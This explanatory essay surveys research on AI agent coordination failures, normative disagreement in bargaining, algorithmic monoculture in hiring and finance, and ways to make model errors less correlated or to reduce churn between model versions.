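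All three functions are impartial, because they would give the same score if the two firms swapped gains. But if the buyer's developer trains a utilitarian agent and the supplier's developer trains an egalitarian one, the agents choose different schedules and both firms get nothing, even though neither agent has cheated or misunderstood the situation. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

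Some bargaining problems are easier to resolve. If one agreement gave the firms 3 and 2 and the other gave them 2 and 3, every impartial function would select a fair coin toss between them, provided both agents could see the result. Impartiality also rules out some demands, such as the second firm insisting on (1, 11) when (15, 10) is available. Normative disagreement arises in asymmetric problems where reasonable ideas of fairness support different agreements.

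The researchers trained agents in two such bargaining games and in two social dilemmas, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side is tempted to cheat but there is one clear way to cooperate. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the dilemmas. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with agents that shared their welfare function than with their training partners, and much worse with agents that had a different welfare function.

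Agents can also end up with different norms by accident. One of the training methods, LOLA, does not use an explicit welfare function. In the game with the payoffs above, some LOLA training runs settled on one agreement and some on the other, and agents from different runs failed when paired with each other.

Agents may also mistake a different idea of fairness for cheating. In one game, two agents earn rewards by collecting coins, and one of them gains more from the coins they collect together. An egalitarian agent considers it fair for the other player to take an extra coin now and then, but a utilitarian agent may treat this as breaking their agreement and retaliate.

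Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive agents, each of which has a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different function on the list, the agent chooses again from the list. It punishes its partner only for behaviour that no function on the list would justify. If both delivery agents accept both schedules and choose again at random after each clash, they have a 50% chance of matching in each round, so they lose one round on average before they agree.

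In the repeated version of the delivery game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no function in common. Results improved even if only one agent was adaptive. But an adaptive agent is easy to exploit, as the average gains per round after any early clashes show:

| | Supplier's agent accepts both | Supplier's agent insists on late |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent accepts both** | Buyer 3, supplier 1.5 | Buyer 2, supplier 2 |
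| **Buyer's agent insists on early** | Buyer 4, supplier 1 | Buyer 0, supplier 0 |

The buyer and the supplier each gain by making their own agent stubborn if the other's agent is flexible. If both agents are stubborn, the firms get nothing. Stastny and colleagues consider this trade-off fundamental, because an agent's willingness to compromise helps prevent a breakdown but also lets the other side exploit that agent.

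The experiments used simple learning agents that knew each other's payoffs and chose from a short list of norms. Real firms often keep their payoffs secret, which would make it harder for an agent to tell whether its partner is cheating or following a different idea of fairness.

### Can agents talk first?

Most of these agents could not talk to each other, but language models usually can. In Cat and Dog, the message "on means cat" would raise the guaranteed score from 5 to 10. Arbitrary conventions should be the easiest to agree on, because no agent has a reason to prefer one over another.

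Human Hanabi players show how well shared conventions can work. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, analysed games from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions. They calculated how often each play would fail if the player knew only the literal content of the hints, then compared this with the actual failure rate. People's plays failed 26 percentage points less often than predicted. For AI agents, the difference ranged from 1.6 points for those trained to take hints literally to 21.7 for those that relied most on conventions. Some of the difference could come from partners hinting at cards that are safe to play, but the results suggest that players get a lot of information from conventions.

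An agent that knows a convention can still fail to coordinate if its partner doesn't follow it. In Hanabi, the "Good Touch Principle" is the convention that players should hint only at cards that will eventually be played. In Hayler and colleagues' simplified version of the game, a common failure was that the model receiving a hint wrongly assumed its partner was following this convention.

Davidson and colleagues used a maze task to test how well language models establish conventions when they can talk freely. Two agents each saw about half of a six-by-six maze and had to agree on every move. The researchers scored each pair by how much of the way to the goal its agreed route covered, from 0 for getting no closer to 1 for reaching it. They tested 32 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

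The researchers first had each model work alone with both partial maps, then split the maps between two copies of it. Nearly every model did worse with its copy than alone. The drop was often especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones. The copies had the same training and, between them, the same information as the single model, so the drop came from having to work through a conversation.

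Pairing different models could worsen performance. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. A stronger partner often helped, but the result also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did.

The difference seems to come from their opening messages. In one example, o3 began by explaining its coordinate system, giving the starting position and asking for the missing cells. GPT-4.1-mini explained the symbols on its map but not how it would refer to locations. When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its style and did not try to establish a shared map. In another test, a single opening message from o3 greatly improved the results of two weaker models, even though one of them took over from o3 immediately afterwards. Bringing in o3 later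 helped less, especially after a long conversation. Talking first can therefore work well if one of the models establishes the right conventions at the start.

More capable models also disagreed about different things. Weak models disagreed least often. Disputes about facts, such as whether a cell was a wall, were most common among models of medium strength. The strongest models were more likely than medium ones to argue about strategy or what their messages meant. Two copies of a model had 40% lower odds of any disagreement than two different models. But when copies did disagree, they were about as likely as different models of similar strength to be arguing about strategy or meaning.

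These disputes do not necessarily indicate poor teamwork. Grok-3-mini was one of the better collaborators and challenged its partners' mistakes, whereas two agents that always agree may move into a wall because neither objects. The results suggest that better reasoning may reduce disagreements about what is on the map without settling how to describe it or who should lead.

Talking helps agents agree on a convention only if they notice they need one. The two Grok-3 agents in the maze could have agreed on the order of their coordinates, but nothing in their opening messages gave them a reason to ask. Two firms' agents may never discuss what "delivered" means because each thinks the answer is obvious. Checking every ambiguity would take too long, and drivers making way for an ambulance may not have time to discuss even one.

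Developers can agree on some conventions in advance. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers were designing standard languages for software agents by the 1990s, yet a 1998 review found that agents from different vendors still could not communicate. Newer standards, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol, can remove many mismatches between agents that adopt them, but agents will still need to work out conventions for situations no standard covers.

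Talking helps less when the agents' interests conflict. The delivery agents could discover that one is utilitarian and the other egalitarian, and they might agree to toss a coin. But the buyer gets 3 on average from a coin toss and 4 from early delivery, so it has a reason to have its agent claim that only early delivery is acceptable. The supplier has the same reason to insist on late delivery. If both do so, the deal can fail even if their agents understand each other perfectly.

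## What goes wrong when AI systems are too alike?

Making AI systems more alike would prevent some of these failures, but similar systems also make the same mistakes. Firms can even make worse decisions after they all switch to the same, more accurate system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that hire from the same group of applicants.

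In their model, each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or use an outside supplier's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter. The recruiters judge independently, but the supplier gives every customer the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

Suppose there are three applicants. Two are good and worth 10 to either firm, and one is weak and worth nothing. Both methods are equally likely to put the good applicants in either order, but they differ in where they put the weak one:

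| | Weak applicant first | Weak applicant second | Weak applicant last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recruiter** | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| **Algorithm** | 0% | 50% | 50% |

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires first always gets a good applicant. The other firm has to take the next name on the same list, which is the weak applicant half the time, so its hire is worth 5 on average. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so each can expect 7.5.

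If both firms use recruiters, the firm that hires first hires the weak applicant 20% of the time, so its hire is worth 8 on average. The second firm chooses from its own recruiter's list. If the first firm hires a good applicant, that list ranks the weak applicant above the remaining good one with probability 0.2 + 0.3/2 = 0.35. If the first firm hires the weak applicant, only good ones remain. The second firm therefore hires the weak applicant 0.8 × 0.35 = 28% of the time, and its hire is worth 7.2 on average. Each firm can expect 7.6, slightly more than with the algorithm.

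The same reasoning gives the results when only one firm uses the algorithm:

| | Firm 2 uses its recruiter | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses its recruiter** | 7.6 each | Firm 1 gets 7.25, firm 2 gets 9 |
| **Firm 1 uses the algorithm** | Firm 1 gets 9, firm 2 gets 7.25 | 7.5 each |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and both make worse hires than if the algorithm had not existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

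### When a better algorithm makes things worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever the rankings meet two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top applicant on each list is better on average than the next applicant on that list. A firm that hires second then prefers an independent ranking to a copy of its rival's. The other condition is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is more likely to leave a good applicant behind.

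The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as a recruiter. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm would rather keep its recruiter. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm would do equally well with either. But the firm would do better still if both firms used recruiters. Just past this point, both firms therefore have reason to adopt the algorithm, even though its greater accuracy doesn't make up for the loss of a second opinion.

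The range in which this happens can be narrow. In the example, the algorithm never puts the weak applicant first and has a 50% chance of putting them second. If that chance varied and everything else stayed the same, the problem would arise only between 48% and 55%. Below 48%, both firms would be better off sharing the algorithm than using recruiters. Above 55%, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would keep its recruiter.

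Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of errors the rankings contain. They always hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking is less likely the more pairs of applicants it puts in the wrong order. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing an algorithm does no harm, because once the first firm has hired, the next applicant on a shared list is as good on average as the top remaining applicant on an independent list of the same accuracy.

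The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one, total value is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four applicants, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. But these losses can occur without the algorithm breaking down or meeting unusual conditions, so firms might never notice them. In some versions of the model, where a bad hire costs more than they produce, sharing the algorithm can turn an overall gain into a loss.

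### The same person rejected everywhere

The model measures harm to firms. Applicants face a different danger, which Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call outcome homogenization. It happens when the same people, or the same groups, get a bad result from every system they deal with. To measure it for individuals, the researchers compare how often all the systems fail the same person with how often that would happen if the failures were independent:

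H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

Suppose three lenders each reject 20% of the same 1,000 applicants. If their decisions are independent, all three will reject about 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 8 people. If all three reject 40 of the same people, that is five times as many as expected (H = 5). If they all use the same model, they will reject the same 200 people, which is 25 times as many (H = 25). Each lender's rejection rate is 20% in all three cases, so an auditor who looked at one lender at a time would see no difference.

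A high H is not always a sign of injustice. For example, Bommasani and colleagues write that every employer may have good reason to reject people who apply to work as lawyers without having passed the bar exam. Their experiments count wrong predictions rather than rejections.

They first tested whether models that share training data make more of the same errors. They trained models for several tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job and whether they have health insurance. In one version, all the models learned from records of the same people, and in the other, each model learned from records of different people from the same source. Sharing records generally raised H and barely changed accuracy. In the census data, the effect was clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so a check that compared only groups could have missed it.

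Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. The researchers built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some from a shared pretrained model and some from scratch. The systems built from scratch failed on more of the same photographs than those with a shared base, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that the systems built from scratch had all learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, while pretraining on a broader collection protected the others. A common supplier is therefore a reason to check for shared errors, but it does not show how many there will be.

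### Four million job applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in real decisions. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that all used the same supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. A model for each position then either recommended them or didn't. Employers typically rejected applicants who weren't recommended, so the researchers counted each missing recommendation as a rejection.

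Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every decision were independent and had that probability of rejection, about 3% of people would be rejected all four times and 0.02% all ten times. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied between positions. The study also calculated a baseline using the rate for each position, and the share of people with no recommendation was above it for every number of applications.

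Part of the explanation is that applicants did not get a fresh assessment each time they applied. Pymetrics reused their game results for 330 days, and most of the games were the same for every position. Also, 42 models screened applicants at more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies that used the same model would get the same score from both.

The researchers compared these results with an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that centralised screening may cause the extra overlap in the pymetrics data.

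However, the comparison has two weaknesses. Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, but real applicants differ in ability, so even independent recruiters would tend to reject the same weak applicants, just as unrelated models can fail on the same hard questions. People who find a job may also stop applying, which would leave more unsuccessful applicants among those with ten applications. Rejections overlapped much more than chance would predict, but the data don't show how much of this came from sharing a supplier.

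In a further test, researchers calculated how 495 pymetrics models would have judged each of 939 applicants. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models, so everyone was suitable for at least some jobs. But when the researchers simulated applications only to positions that similar applicants had tried, people needed 25 applications to bring their chance of getting no recommendations below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

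The study also found that overall pass rates can hide harm to groups. American regulators often look more closely when a group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Across all positions, Black applicants passed at 90% of the rate of white applicants. But in 10.6% of the positions the researchers could test, Black applicants fell below the four-fifths threshold by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

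### Asking models to be different

Hiring systems normally have no instruction to avoid one another's choices. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can behave differently when they have a reason to. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. The instructions were to give any valid answer, to match an unseen partner's answer, or to give a different answer from the partner's. Each model answered each of the 12 questions 50 times under each instruction.

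The researchers then calculated how often two answers agreed:

| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give any valid answer** | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| **Match the partner** | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| **Differ from the partner** | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

The models adjusted their answers when they had to match. On the number question, 79% of their answers were "1", compared with 6% when any number would do. Models do well at this task because some answers stand out. The cat-and-dog game was harder because it had no obvious code for both players to choose.

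When models had to give different answers, they often wrote in their reasoning that they should choose an obscure one. But two copies of a model that avoid obvious answers in the same way can still choose the same obscure answer. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 did so 93% of the time, about as often as when they were trying to match.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and naming a city is far simpler than choosing a business strategy. Comparing people with copies of one model also makes the models look worse, because people are not copies of each other. But even pairs of different models chose the same answer more than twice as often as pairs of people.

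### Why turning up the temperature is not enough

The obvious remedy is to make the models' choices more random by raising the temperature. If a model normally gives an option probability p, setting the temperature to T changes this to

p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the options. Suppose a model chooses between three colours with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. Two copies will choose the same colour about 82% of the time. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities to about 68%, 16% and 16%, and the copies still agree 51% of the time. If they chose completely at random, they would agree only 33% of the time.

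A higher temperature makes a model's most likely choice less dominant, but doesn't change which choice is most likely. It also makes unsuitable words more likely, and Ballestero and colleagues had to leave out models that produced nonsense at extreme settings. In the ten models they could test, the highest temperature reduced agreement somewhat, but the change was not statistically significant, and people's answers still varied more. The lowest temperature increased agreement in all three tasks.

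Raising the temperature may not vary a model's choices if it reasons before it answers, because the added randomness can change the wording of its reasoning without changing its conclusion. A higher temperature can also interfere with tasks where agreement is useful. For example, a setting that helps two agents choose different suppliers could make them less likely to choose the same meeting place.

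Asking each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random worked better. Copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time, and different models 4%. The models could therefore produce enough answers to differ more often, but they still did not choose evenly from their lists. An ordinary random number generator could make the choice instead. An agent that chooses evenly among n options will differ from its partner with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the partner does, so with 100 cities the two would differ 99% of the time.

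Choosing at random works well when any option will do, such as when two agents need to search different parts of a database. It is less attractive when some options are better than others, because an agent may pick a bad one.

### Many copies acting at once

With many systems, similarity can turn a minor mistake into a large one. Suppose 100 investment funds each have a 10% chance of selling a certain share on a given day. Ten will sell on average, whether or not their decisions are related. But the standard deviation of the number that sell is

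√(n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

where n is the number of funds, p is the probability that each one sells, and ρ is the correlation between any two funds' decisions. If the funds decide independently, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is 3, so days with more than 20 sellers are rare. If ρ is 0.2, it rises to about 14. If all the funds act on the same model's advice, ρ is 1, and all 100 sell on one day in ten.

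Adding more funds makes the share that sells more predictable if the funds decide independently, but much less so if their decisions are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of that share stays above 13 percentage points however many funds there are. A bank or regulator that tested each fund separately would find nothing unusual, because every fund still sells on 10% of days.

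Markets had this problem before language models. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' methods of assessing credit had become alike and failed together when the economy changed. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2022 that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, had raised similar concerns about AI in finance. Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Cao, Wang and Yang as evidence that access to generative AI has produced a monoculture in cryptocurrency markets. Cryptocurrency traders may not behave like banks or pension funds, so direct evidence from larger markets would be more informative.

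Copies of one model are an extreme case, because they share every parameter. If a model has a mistaken idea about when to break a rule, every copy may act on it whenever the situation arises, whereas an employee's colleagues may not share the employee's mistake. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, accepts that a version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views. It therefore asks Claude to give human oversight priority over its own broader ethical judgement, so that people can correct such problems before they spread.

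### Making errors less alike

Buying from different suppliers is the simplest remedy. It reduced agreement from 27% to 9% when Ballestero and colleagues asked models to differ, and it greatly reduced the number of applicants without an interview in Kim and colleagues' simulation. But models from different suppliers may still make the same errors, and firms may have little reason to choose a different supplier from their rivals. In the two-firm example, the firms make the best hires overall when one uses the algorithm and the other uses its recruiter, for a combined 16.25 compared with 15 when both use the algorithm. But the firm with the recruiter gets less than its rival and would do better by switching to the algorithm, so somebody would have to compensate it or require it to keep using the recruiter.

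A lottery can protect people even if every organisation uses the same model. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) bases its case for lotteries on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, giving each an equal chance respects both claims. If one claim is slightly stronger, Broome argues, that patient should have a better chance, but the other should still have some chance.

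A lottery can make each person's chance proportional to the strength of their claim. If three applicants for one job have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their chances are 45%, 30% and 25%. Suppose ten employers use the same scores and each make one offer. If they all choose the top applicant, the third will get no offers. If each holds its own lottery, the third applicant has only about a 6% chance (0.75^10) of getting no offers. The lotteries must be independent, since ten employers that copied the result of one draw would all choose the same person.

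The strongest applicant in this example will lose each lottery more often than not. That seems unfair if the scores are accurate, and employers will resist it. Jain and colleagues reply that scores are often uncertain, and that always choosing the top scorer treats a guess as a fact. In a census dataset often used to predict income, 95% of people have the same recorded features as both high earners and low earners. Jain and colleagues also argue that many forms of randomisation reduce accuracy only slightly. Lotteries are easier to defend when applicants' scores are too close to separate reliably than when the differences are large and well established.

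Developers could also train several accurate models to make different mistakes. Cohen and colleagues study how one supplier could do this for k firms, so that all k models rarely fail the same person. The most direct method is to train each model on separate data. If three models trained on independent samples each have a 20% chance of being wrong about an applicant, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But the supplier needs three times as much data as it would for one model of the same accuracy.

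Some of that extra data is unavoidable. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable probability that all the models fail a particular person. Reducing γ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 doubles log(1/γ), so the minimum amount of data roughly doubles too.

More data may not be necessary if the training method is "replicable", meaning that training on a new sample with the same random seed will usually produce exactly the same model. The errors therefore depend mainly on the seed, which a supplier can change for free. If 20% of seeds produce a model that is wrong about an applicant, five models with different seeds will all be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of all the models failing together shrinks exponentially with the number of models, at a rate that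 depends on how replicable the method is. The results cover models that give yes/no answers to questions with a right answer. They do not show how to make large language models fail differently, or how to vary their judgements about values.

### One good system or several worse ones?

A large enough loss of accuracy can outweigh the benefit of diversity. Suppose all three employers in a market use one shared system that wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants, shutting them out completely. If the employers instead use separate systems that each wrongly reject 30%, and the errors are independent, only 2.7% of qualified applicants are rejected by all three. But the average qualified applicant gets 0.9 wrong rejections from the three employers, compared with 0.15 under the shared system.

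If the separate systems also make many of the same errors, they may do worse on both counts. In this example, they shut out more people than the shared system once H rises above 5/2.7, or about 1.9. But if the separate systems were nearly as accurate as the shared one, each wrongly rejecting 6%, they would shut out more people only if H were above about 230, which would require their errors to overlap almost completely. The case for a shared system therefore depends on how much more accurate it is and how independent the alternatives' errors would be.

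How much similarity matters also depends on whether people get several chances. A patient who sees only one doctor doesn't benefit if another hospital's diagnostic system makes different mistakes. For that patient, the most accurate system is best, unless someone uses a second system to check the first.

There is a limit to how much a shared algorithm can harm firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the two-firm model from Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 paper to any number of firms and sources of advice. It proves that if each firm chooses the advice that is best for itself, the total value of the people hired will be at least half of what the firms could have achieved by choosing together.

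The proof compares the firms' actual hires with the people they would hire under the best possible combination of advice. If other firms have already taken people from this second group worth at least half its total value, the actual hires must be worth at least that much. Otherwise, people worth more than half the total are still available when the firms that would hire them come to choose, and those firms could do about as well by switching advice. Since no firm wants to switch, the actual hires must already be worth at least half the total.

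A guarantee of half still allows a large loss, though the researchers find it reassuring. The guarantee also holds only if every ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings can be arbitrarily biased, there is no limit to how much worse the firms' choices can be than the best combination. A shared algorithm that consistently underrates one group can break the ordering condition, and such bias is one of the main reasons people worry about monoculture.

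Firms may also avoid some of the loss by taking their rivals into account instead of simply following the shared algorithm's ranking. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that this can greatly improve total welfare. For example, a firm that knows its rivals have the same list could interview good applicants lower down whom the others are likely to overlook. The paper also describes earlier work by Peng and Garg, in which monoculture leaves firms worse off but can make the average applicant better off. An average gain would not help the applicants whom every firm rejects.

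## Could divergence be eliminated, and should it be?

The dangers of sameness do not justify every difference, because two systems may treat identical cases differently for no defensible reason. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty language models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, on the conference's own form. In a small sample, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, gave 82% of papers a score on the accept side, while Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, gave only 12% such a score. On a random sample of 183 papers, the share fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions.

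### The case for uniformity

An author whose paper got a low score from the newer version could reasonably ask why, when the older one would probably have passed it. The only answer is that the conference changed models, which has nothing to do with the paper. Human reviewers are inconsistent too. Guo calculated that across 36,464 submissions to the same conference, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. But one model can review every paper, which no person could do. Since an organisation can now treat similar cases alike, it needs a reason not to.

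Uniformity also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that an audit describes only the model tested. If the provider then changes the model, the result no longer applies to the system in use, but nothing in the result shows this. A regulator overseeing ten lenders with ten changing systems has to keep repeating ten audits, whereas if the lenders all used one fixed system, one audit would be enough and one developer would answer for its faults.

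When systems differ, people can try several until one gives the answer they want. In one request that Zhang and colleagues gave to twelve models, a 30-year-old with $20,000 wanted to retire as fast as possible and asked for exact investments, dates and prices, with no explanations. OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 supplied them, while most of the other models responded very differently. A user who disliked a cautious reply could have tried another model.

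Shopping around does the most damage when a request is dangerous, because help from one system may be enough. If n systems each refuse with probability r, independently, the chance that at least one helps is

1 − r^n

If twelve systems each refuse a request 95% of the time, and their refusals are independent, the chance that at least one complies is 46%. Real systems tend to refuse the same requests, which lowers that chance, but a determined user still needs to find only the most permissive system. Some limits therefore protect people only if every system observes them.

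These arguments assume the shared treatment would be acceptable. If the conference used Opus 5.5 for every paper, authors would get consistent reviews. But only 12% of the papers in Guo's small sample would score on the accept side, compared with 31% of human reviews of the same papers. A shared error would also reach everyone, with no second system to catch it.

### Giving everyone the same model

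Putting everyone on one model would remove the differences that come from training, which are often larger than a model's own changes over time. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked how models scored the same presidential actions from day to day. For Gemini, Sonnet and two settings of Opus, scores given 25 days apart differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62. On the same day, their scores typically differed from other models' by 0.67 to 0.88. Mistral's scores drifted more, by about 1.0, mostly because of a single mid-month change to its system.

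Pinning the model version would prevent some of this drift. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a large change in the behavior of a Claude model whose weights and configuration, according to Anthropic, stay fixed. At the low reasoning effort setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of replies in June and in none later. The study concludes that fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behavior, because users cannot control the software that serves the model.

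Even a perfectly stable model would behave differently with different system prompts, tools, memories and principals. Deterministic inference removes random variation between answers to identical requests, but it doesn't affect these differences. It also makes wrong answers repeatable, which helps an engineer find the fault but doesn't help the person who receives the answer. Eliminating divergence would also require someone to stop people from using other models.

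### Giving every model the same rules

A less drastic plan is to let developers keep their own models but train them all to one specification. Zhang and colleagues' study offers evidence on how much this would reduce divergence, because five of its twelve models came from OpenAI and shared a specification.

The researchers began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs from them. For each pair, they had three AI models write a request that brought the two values into conflict. They then added versions in which the user leaned towards one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests, from which they selected 300,000 varied ones.

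Five Anthropic models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), then matched each model's answer to a point on that scale. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values produced the wider spread.

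The researchers set the threshold for high disagreement at a standard deviation of 1.5. Six models scoring 2 and six scoring 5 would just reach it, while eleven scoring 3 and one scoring 6 would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.8. On over 220,000 requests, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and on over 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially.

To test compliance, the researchers gave OpenAI's specification to three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). An answer from an OpenAI model failed if a majority of the judges considered it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five OpenAI models failed in 9.7% of high-disagreement scenarios, but in only 0.7% of low-disagreement ones.

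If five models try different responses and all fail, the specification may not allow any acceptable response, since varied attempts should have a better chance of finding one. For example, some requests for sensitive information could have come from a legitimate researcher. Answering them broke the specification's safety rules, and refusing broke its instruction to "assume best intentions". Training the models to follow the specification more closely could not resolve that contradiction.

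A rough calculation also suggests that the failures had a common cause. In a separate sample of high-disagreement scenarios, at least one of the five models failed 82.1% of the time. If each model failed independently at the same rate f, then

1 − (1 − f)^5 = 0.821

At a failure rate of about 29%, all five would fail together about 0.2% of the time if their failures were independent. The actual figure was 5.1%. The common cause could be the text, the models' shared training, or an error shared by the judges.

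Some divergence breaks no rule. When a user asked how to make self-defence tools, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others only refused, and the judges passed every answer. In another case, the models behaved alike but departed from their specification, which required them to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. They all refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good.

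The judges also interpreted the rules differently. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was only 0.42. In one scenario, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the model's answer because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for leaving out well-established science. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, all five models would have failed in 49.4% of high-disagreement scenarios instead of 9.7%.

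AI models wrote the requests, answered them, scored the answers and judged compliance, and some models did more than one of these jobs. A blind spot they share could look like a flaw in the specification. The sample also omits many of the most dangerous requests, because the models refused to write them. A human panel could better estimate how many failures were real. The study is stronger evidence that the specification has gaps than it is for any particular rate of violations.

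Putting the rules in a prompt may not work either. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, then put each model's own ranking in its system prompt and gave it a series of dilemmas. Adding the ranking rarely made the model's choices match it and often made the match worse. When models could answer "depends" or treat two values as equal, they did so in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. Tests that force a choice can therefore make models' priorities look firmer than they are.

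Guo found a similar problem after giving two models a much simpler instruction, to score papers on the basis that the conference accepted about 30% of them. Opus 5.5 still gave accepting scores to 12% of papers, while Opus 4.6's share rose to 92%. But the two versions ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on a larger sample. A conference could therefore reduce the difference by taking the top 30% of each version's ranking instead of relying on its scores.

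Shared advice worked better in the cat-and-dog game, where it could direct agents to a safe option that didn't depend on a convention. When two values conflict, there is often no such option.

### Matching a new version to the old one

Developers can also train a new model to behave like the one it replaces. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate* (2016), defined churn as the share of cases on which two models' predictions differ. Suppose a company replaces a model that is 90% accurate with one that is 91% accurate. On yes/no questions, churn could be anywhere from 1% to 19%:

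| | Least churn | Most churn |
|---|---|---|
| **Both versions right** | 90% | 81% |
| **Only the new version right** | 1% | 10% |
| **Only the old version right** | 0% | 9% |
| **Both versions wrong** | 9% | 0% |

The gain in accuracy is the same, but with the most churn, 9% of cases go from right under the old version to wrong under the new one. The company could confirm the improvement by checking ten of the changed predictions with the least churn, but would need to check almost a thousand with the most.

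Cormier and colleagues tried to reduce churn by changing the answers that the new model learns from. The new model learns from a mixture of the true answer and the old prediction where the old model was right, and from a weaker version of the true answer where the old model was wrong. This reduced churn in all nine tests, by 14% to 46%, with little effect on accuracy. In one test, however, accuracy dropped sharply when the new model followed the old one too closely.

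Even retraining the same network causes some churn. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) reduced it by 35% by training copies together so that they learned from each other. In *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) showed that training a new model to imitate the old one is equivalent to training it with an explicit limit on churn. In *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) kept both versions and combined their predictions, because they found it difficult to keep a single model consistent while it learned.

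*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024) adapted the approach to language models. During extra training, its model learned from the new version when it predicted the right token and from the old version when it did not. As a result, up to 40% fewer answers changed from right to wrong. *MUSCLE* also argues that if a new model can't give a better answer, it should repeat the old mistake, because users may have learned to work around it. That makes sense for experienced users, but it preserves an error that may mislead everyone else.

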